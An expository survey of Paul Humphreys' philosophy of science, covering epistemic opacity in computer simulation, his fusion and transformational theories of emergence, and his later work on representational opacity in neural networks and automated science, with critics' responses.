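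### Does simulation raise new philosophical problems?

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss thought philosophers were exaggerating the novelty of simulation. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, they agreed that it had changed science but argued that it raised "few if any new philosophical problems". They separated two questions. The first, whether a model represents its target correctly, applies to all models, including those people solve on paper. The second, whether a computer's answer is close enough to the true solution, is for mathematicians.

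Frigg and Reiss's example against Humphreys was a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. Physicists can solve its equation analytically if the hinge is locked, but they need a computer if it moves freely. The symbols for angle, position and momentum mean the same in both cases, so Frigg and Reiss saw no reason to think that the equation relates to the world in a new way when a computer is needed. Nobody would have to reinterpret the equation if a mathematician later discovered a formula for the solution.

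Humphreys replied that they had confused what an equation means with how people apply it. Even if the symbols keep their meaning, somebody still has to use the equation to make a prediction, and for the free hinge that requires a process nobody can follow. A new formula would make a difference because it would remove the opacity.

He also accused philosophers of relying too much on what is possible in principle. Frigg and Reiss had imagined a computer that calculates every state of a system in no time, and Humphreys called this "a philosophical fantasy". A weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting, even though in principle it gives the right answer, so the speed of real machines affects what scientists can know. He granted that arguments about what is possible in principle have their uses, such as showing that some kinds of knowledge are impossible.

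Frigg and Reiss show that simulation needs no new theory of what symbols mean. Humphreys addresses a different question, how scientists come to know things, and shows that a theory of meaning leaves out much of the answer. It is harder to settle whether what it leaves out counts as philosophy, and Humphreys admitted that he could only point to similarities with problems people already call philosophical.

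Frigg and Reiss also conceded more than their summary suggests. They accepted that simulation raises a new problem for modelling, though a version of an old one about testing several hypotheses together. If a model solved correctly on paper fits the data badly, its assumptions must be wrong, but a simulation may fit badly because of its assumptions or its method of calculation. Two errors can also cancel out and produce a good fit. This problem weakens their claim that the two questions separate cleanly, since modellers sometimes choose equations partly to offset errors in the calculation.

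One difficulty with Humphreys' appeal to practice is that "possible in practice" has no clear boundary. *The (un)necessity of computer simulations*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, asks whether we should allow one lifetime or the lifetimes of everyone who has ever lived. It discusses a 2024 argument by Krämer and colleagues that physicists did not need simulations to discover the Higgs boson. If discovering it without them would have taken another ten years, it is unclear whether that counts as impossible in practice. But Humphreys' main examples are not borderline, since nobody could calculate a modern weather forecast by hand before the weather arrived.

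### Opacity and trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in February 2026, treats it as accepted that simulations are epistemically opaque. It also reports Ramón Alvarado's objection that ordinary opacity is not a very informative concept, because almost any technology is opaque to somebody. The objection doesn't apply to essential opacity, which no amount of study would remove.

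The current dispute is over whether people can have good reason to trust a process that is opaque in this stronger sense. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that they can. On their view, computational reliabilism, scientists may trust a simulation without knowing every step inside it, provided it usually gives correct results. They may judge this from outside evidence, such as the competence of its builders and the methods used to test it.

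Alvarado objected in 2025 that people also need to know how a device fails, and that opacity matters most when it does. A good record does not show where the next error will come from. Testing every route through the software is impractical, because a typical scientific program may have more than a hundred million. Computational reliabilism is most convincing for predictions such as daily weather forecasts, which people can check the next day. It is harder to apply to a simulation of conditions a century from now, which nobody can check yet.

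## What did he argue in his later work on emergence and neural networks?

In the 1990s Humphreys took up a problem from the philosophy of mind. Many philosophers think that minds, living things and chemical compounds have properties beyond those of their particles. They then have to explain what these higher-level properties cause, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that such properties cause nothing.

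Suppose Ann has a headache and reaches for an aspirin. Her headache depends on the state of her brain. Philosophers say that it supervenes on that state, meaning that the headache could not have been different unless something in her brain had been different too. But the brain state is enough to move her arm, through her nerves and muscles. So unless every such movement has two complete causes, the headache does not cause it. Saying that the headache causes a later mental state instead does not avoid the problem, because Kim held that the only way to bring about a property that supervenes on a physical state is to bring about that physical state.

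Kim's reasoning, known as the exclusion argument, applies to much more than headaches. Manafu (2015) points out in *The Prospects for Fusion Emergence* that it calls into question the causes that chemists and biologists cite, and implies that even within physics only the most basic properties have effects.

### Fusion

Humphreys (1997), in *How Properties Emerge*, answered a generalized version of Kim's argument by proposing that some higher-level properties do not exist at the same time as the properties they come from. Suppose an object x has property P and an object y has property Q. The two properties then fuse into a single property, written [P * Q], which belongs to x and y together. P and Q no longer exist separately, and the effects of [P * Q] cannot be divided into some due to P and some due to Q. Kim's argument requires two candidate causes of the same effect, and after fusion there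 is only one. A fused property can also turn directly into another fused property without P and Q being recreated first.

Humphreys thought the clearest cases were entangled states in quantum mechanics. Take two electrons, each of which can have spin up (U) or spin down (D), in a joint state made up equally of UD and DU. If each electron had a state of its own, aU + bD for one and cU + dD for the other, the state of the pair would be their product:

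acUU + adUD + bcDU + bdDD

The entangled state has no UU part, so a or c must be 0. But if a is 0, the UD part disappears, and if c is 0, the DU part disappears. The entangled state has both parts, so no combination of separate states can produce it.

By 2008 he was also calling the covalent bond, in which two atoms share electrons, a "core example" of fusion. The shared electrons spread over the whole molecule, and the molecule has slightly less energy than the separate atoms. He contrasted this with the ionic bond, in which charged atoms attract each other but, on his view, are merely arranged in a certain way.

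Manafu objects that chemists recognise no sharp line between ionic and covalent bonds. They compare how strongly each atom attracts electrons, and generally call a bond ionic if the difference is above 1.6 on the usual scale and non-polar covalent if it is below 0.5. These cut-offs vary between textbooks, and no bond is purely ionic. This is awkward for Humphreys, because bonds differ by degrees but a property either goes out of existence or it doesn't. The objection does not, however, show that the atoms in a hydrogen molecule fail to fuse.

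The philosopher Hong Yu Wong had already asked what happens to a system whose basic properties vanish, since it may need them to keep working. Humphreys replied that fusion uses up only some properties, or only part of a quantity. Manafu accepts that this is consistent but sees no independent reason to expect the properties that fuse to be the ones the system can do without.

Wong's other objection, that mental states seem to occur together with brain states, is harder to answer. A neurologist can record Ann's neurons firing while her head hurts, but if the headache were a fusion of those brain states, they should no longer exist. Fusion works best for pairs of electrons, but Kim's argument is most troublesome for the sciences of larger things, including minds.

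### Transformation

In *Emergence: A Philosophical Account* (2016), Humphreys set out a broader theory against a background he called generative atomism. On this view, a system's present and future properties depend only on its basic units and the laws governing them, and the units' essential properties never change. Orbiter's *Out of Nowhere* illustrates atomism with Lego bricks, which keep their shape, weight and colour when someone takes apart a model of one building and makes the Eiffel Tower from the pieces. The units need not be tiny. Yates (2018) explains in *Emergence*, a review of the book, that a person counts as an atom of everyday psychology where beliefs are concerned, because no part of a person has beliefs.

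Humphreys' alternative was transformational emergence, in which the basic units themselves change into units of a different kind. He presented it to philosophers of mind in four essays for the Brains Blog. *1. Transformational Emergence* introduces the idea with a mob. In his example, normally rational people gather, affect each other over several hours, and become irrational and violent. Their changed psychology may now explain the mob's violence, although their psychology when they arrived could not. Philosophers often treat such violence instead as a property of the whole group that its members' psychology cannot explain. Humphreys used the mob only to introduce the idea, since neuroscience might one day explain both the members' original state and their changed one.

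For an example he believed in, Humphreys turned to particle physics. According to the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, a muon has no parts. It lasts about two millionths of a second and then usually turns into an electron and two kinds of neutrino. It cannot have broken up into these particles, because it did not contain them. In *2. The Origin of the Universe Argument*, Humphreys counted this as emergence because the new particles come from the muon, exist independently of it and have distinctly different properties. The process involves no higher level and no whole acting on its parts. Conservation laws also limit what a muon can become, so he thought physicists could explain the change rather than accept it as a brute fact.

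He therefore separated two meanings of "fundamental". Something can be fundamental because it has no parts, or because it was present at the beginning. In *3. Two Types of Fundamentality*, Humphreys used the distinction against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that the basic physical facts determine nearly all other natural facts, though not the facts about conscious experience. Humphreys imagined a world that works like a game of checkers, with black and white particles that only move forwards. When a black particle reaches the far edge, it becomes a red one, which can also move backwards. The laws for black and white particles determine when a red particle appears but not what it does afterwards, so an observer would have to wait for one to appear and watch it to find out.

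One reader of the blog answered that a full description of the black particles must include what happens at the edge, and therefore the red particles. Humphreys replied that red particles are a different type of thing, and that facts about black particles don't settle what a red particle does on its own. A defender of Chalmers could say that the black particles had, from the start, a hidden disposition to produce everything red particles will ever do. Humphreys thought this went beyond what such defenders had meant by the physical facts.

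It also leads to what he called the origin of the universe problem, which he admitted he had not solved. If new kinds of thing keep appearing, the universe's earliest state must somehow have contained the means of producing them all, including minds. Without a solution, he said, the question of how emergence happens comes back "at a deeper level".

### Kinds of emergence and the objections

Humphreys did not expect one theory to cover everything that people call emergent, and he distinguished three kinds:

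- Ontological emergence, in which something objectively new appears in the world, such as an electron from a muon.
- Inferential emergence, in which people cannot derive a feature from what they know about the system it comes from.
- Conceptual emergence, in which people need new concepts to understand or describe something effectively.

He held that synchronic emergence, which relates properties at a single time, is always inferential or conceptual, though he set consciousness aside as too uncertain to judge. He thought ontological emergence is diachronic, meaning it involves change over time.

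Yates asks what ontological emergence adds to the other kinds. In each kind, Humphreys looked for a feature that comes from something else and shows at least some of these marks: novelty, autonomy and holism (belonging to a whole). But he found the same marks in patterns on a computer grid, where each cell follows a simple rule about its neighbours and nothing ontologically new appears. Iron magnets raise a similar problem. Below a certain temperature, the tiny magnets inside the metal line up, apparently through ordinary interactions between neighbours, and the whole piece stays magnetized. The magnet has new effects, but its units do not seem to have changed in kind, and Yates could not tell whether Humphreys counted it as ontologically emergent.

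Yates's other main objection is about explanation. Humphreys excluded the mob because a deeper science might explain how its members change, so a transformation seems to count as emergent only if nothing deeper explains it. People must then accept it with what emergentists used to call "natural piety", which Humphreys had hoped to avoid. Yates adds that many physicists do not regard the Standard Model as a final theory, and suspects that its unexplained transformations are part of the reason.

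Humphreys could reasonably say that the laws of particle physics explain muon decay as well as any basic law explains anything, but someone who thinks consciousness arises from the brain by a basic law could call that law an explanation too. His better argument is that physicists have tested laws for muons and can calculate with them, while philosophers who appeal to supervenience usually have only the claim that one thing depends on another.

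The theory met resistance from philosophers of mind, partly because it changed the question they were asking. Eric Thomson, commenting on the blog, wanted to know how his brain was conscious right now, whatever its history. He also doubted that new particles were "emergence in any traditional sense", since a physicalist could simply add them to the list of physical things. Humphreys answered that emergence is a relation, so a particle that appeared spontaneously would not count, and one that came from something else would count only if the earlier thing had been transformed. This makes the definition stricter, but it still doesn't explain consciousness. Humphreys recommended dropping consciousness as a test case because he thought it was slowing progress.

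Philosophers of physics found the idea more useful. In *A New Look at Emergence. Or when After is Different*, Guay and Sartenaer (2016) developed their own version of transformational emergence, which they described as only "weakly ontological". Their main example was the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer collectively behave like particles with a fraction of an electron's charge.

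### Second thoughts in 2019

*Philosophical Papers* (2019) contains fourteen reprinted papers and one new one. Its four parts cover computational science, emergence, probability, and a mixture of explanation, ontology and social behaviour, with postscripts in which Humphreys looks back at the papers. In the new paper, he simulates people who do not simply maximize their own gains in situations where each person's actions change the results for others, as when herders overgraze a shared pasture. He concludes that some constraints on self-interest deserve encouragement.

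In the postscript on emergence, Humphreys came to treat fusion as a special case of transformation. He also reconsidered six criteria for emergence that he had proposed in 1997. He decided that only synchronic accounts should require holism, because the products of a muon's decay, for example, are not properties of any whole.

He also changed how he spoke about levels. In 1997 he had described a hierarchy with at least one level of properties for each science, in which fusion carried properties from one level up to the next. He later said that talk of levels is often a methodological convenience and does not describe how the world is arranged. This is a considerable retreat from the picture he had used fusion to defend, but it fits his later theory, in which an electron is on no higher level than the muon it came from.

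### Reading the inside of a neural network

Humphreys' interest in representation, and in computations that people cannot follow, led him to machine learning. From 2017 he co-directed the Human and Machine Intelligence group with a computer scientist. The group planned a three-year project to compare how people and computers learn, understand and represent things, according to the University of Virginia's *Prof. Paul Humphreys co-directs new project on Human and Machine Intelligence*.

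The same year he published *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* with Rafael Alvarado (not the Ramón Alvarado who criticized the idea of epistemic opacity). They described how "big data" had stopped meaning a technical problem for large organizations and come to stand for a new economic and cultural order. They also asked whether people might never be able to know some of the representations inside computers, because these have features that match no familiar concept in language.

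Representational opacity differs from the epistemic opacity of his earlier work, which Schliesser (2026) also calls "Humphreys opacity" in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*. Someone could check every step of a small neural network's arithmetic and still not know what the numbers in its middle stand for. In the rabbit and fox model, the modeller decided that R stands for rabbits, but nobody assigns meanings to the inner parts of a neural network. One feature of an image may be spread over many parts, and each part may help to represent many features.

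For the last of his blog essays, Humphreys, in *4. Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, classified representations in two ways. An explicit representation shows what it refers to as it stands, while an implicit one needs some transformation first. People can examine and understand a transparent representation, but not an opaque one. He gave an example of each combination:

| | Transparent | Opaque |
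|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | The axioms of arithmetic | Hieroglyphics before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone |
| **Implicit** | An encrypted message | A sinogram from a CT scanner |

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and records how much gets through. Plotting the results by direction produces a sinogram, a pattern of overlapping waves that most people cannot interpret. A mathematical operation, the inverse Radon transform, turns the sinogram into a recognisable picture of a slice through the body. Humphreys noted that some expert radiographers can reportedly read certain sinograms directly, so whether a representation is opaque depends partly on who is looking.

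He then asked whether anyone could do the same for convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by passing them through a series of layers. At first people did not understand why these networks worked so well. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had devised a way to map a layer's activity back to pixels, which gives a picture of what the layer responds to. On this reading, the first layer represents edges, the next represents combinations of edges, and so on until the network classifies the image.

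Humphreys had thought that layered neural networks seemed good candidates for emergence, because each layer has new representations that seem independent of the earlier ones. Pictures of these representations weakened the case. If each layer combines what the previous layer represented, anyone who knows the steps can see how the later representations arise. He preferred this kind of detailed study to general claims that one level depends on another.

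Humphreys left open whether the readable pictures were artifacts of the method used to make them. Radiologists can compare a CT picture with what a surgeon finds, and they know how the scanner produced the sinogram. Researchers studying a network's inner layer have no comparable object to inspect directly. A method that turns any activity into pixels will always produce some picture, and people are good at seeing edges and shapes. Researchers could run the same method on an untrained network, and if the pictures looked equally meaningful, they would have to suspect the method. They could also disable the feature a picture seems to show and see whether the network's answers change as expected.

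Even a successful test of this kind would leave open what "represents" means. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes a functional sense, which concerns what something does inside a system, from a relational one, which concerns how a model corresponds to its target. Disabling part of a network tests what that part does, but does not by itself show that the part corresponds to something in the world.

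In reply to a reader, Humphreys also questioned whether the parts of an image combine in a network as reliably as words combine in a sentence, since covering part of an object can make a network suddenly fail, while people easily recognise half-hidden things. He thought it unsurprising that many networks' inner representations matched human concepts, because the networks had been trained on images that people had labelled. He wanted to hear of a network trained without labels whose representations matched no ordinary concept but could still be given a stable interpretation. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, still calls it an open question how scientists should use their own categories to interpret representations spread across a network.

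### Automated science

As early as 2011, Humphreys wrote that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Instruments had already replaced the senses for many purposes, and he thought computers might also replace human ways of representing the world and reasoning about it. In what he called the hybrid scenario, people and machines work together, and someone has to translate the machine's results into terms people understand. Opaque representations make this translation hard, and perhaps sometimes impossible.

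He returned to the subject in "Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed" (2020), a chapter in a book edited by Bertolaso and Sterpetti on whether machines will replace scientists. He granted that people build the hardware and choose a network's general design, but he argued that the computer constructs the details of its internal representations. These may pick out unfamiliar features of reality that people may be unable to interpret. In a 2021 chapter he sketched a notion of "machine knowledge", meaning what can be known from a machine's point of view.

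Ratti calls this view pessimistic, though the title of the 2020 chapter suggests a milder one. He argues that scientists keep more control than Humphreys allowed, and uses cancer research as his example. Biologists cannot turn a very large machine-learning model into an account of which molecules act on which, so the model's opacity matters when they want to explain cancer. But they also want to sort tumours into types, and they can check a model's sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how it works.

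This is right, but an error that Ratti himself describes shows the limits of such checks. A network may label scans as cancerous by using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. If the images used for checking contain the same information, the network will pass the check.

Ratti also points out that people choose the data and decide what counts as success. A team building a tumour detector, for instance, has to decide whether missing a real tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. These decisions give scientists some control over what a system is for, but Humphreys worried about whether they can understand what it has found.

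Ratti's last argument partly supports Humphreys. Machine-learning tools are good at prediction and classification, so biologists who rely on them may come to value those goals more than explaining mechanisms, which many had seen as the aim of biology. If they keep control only by asking for classifications instead of mechanisms, they have still lost something because of opacity.
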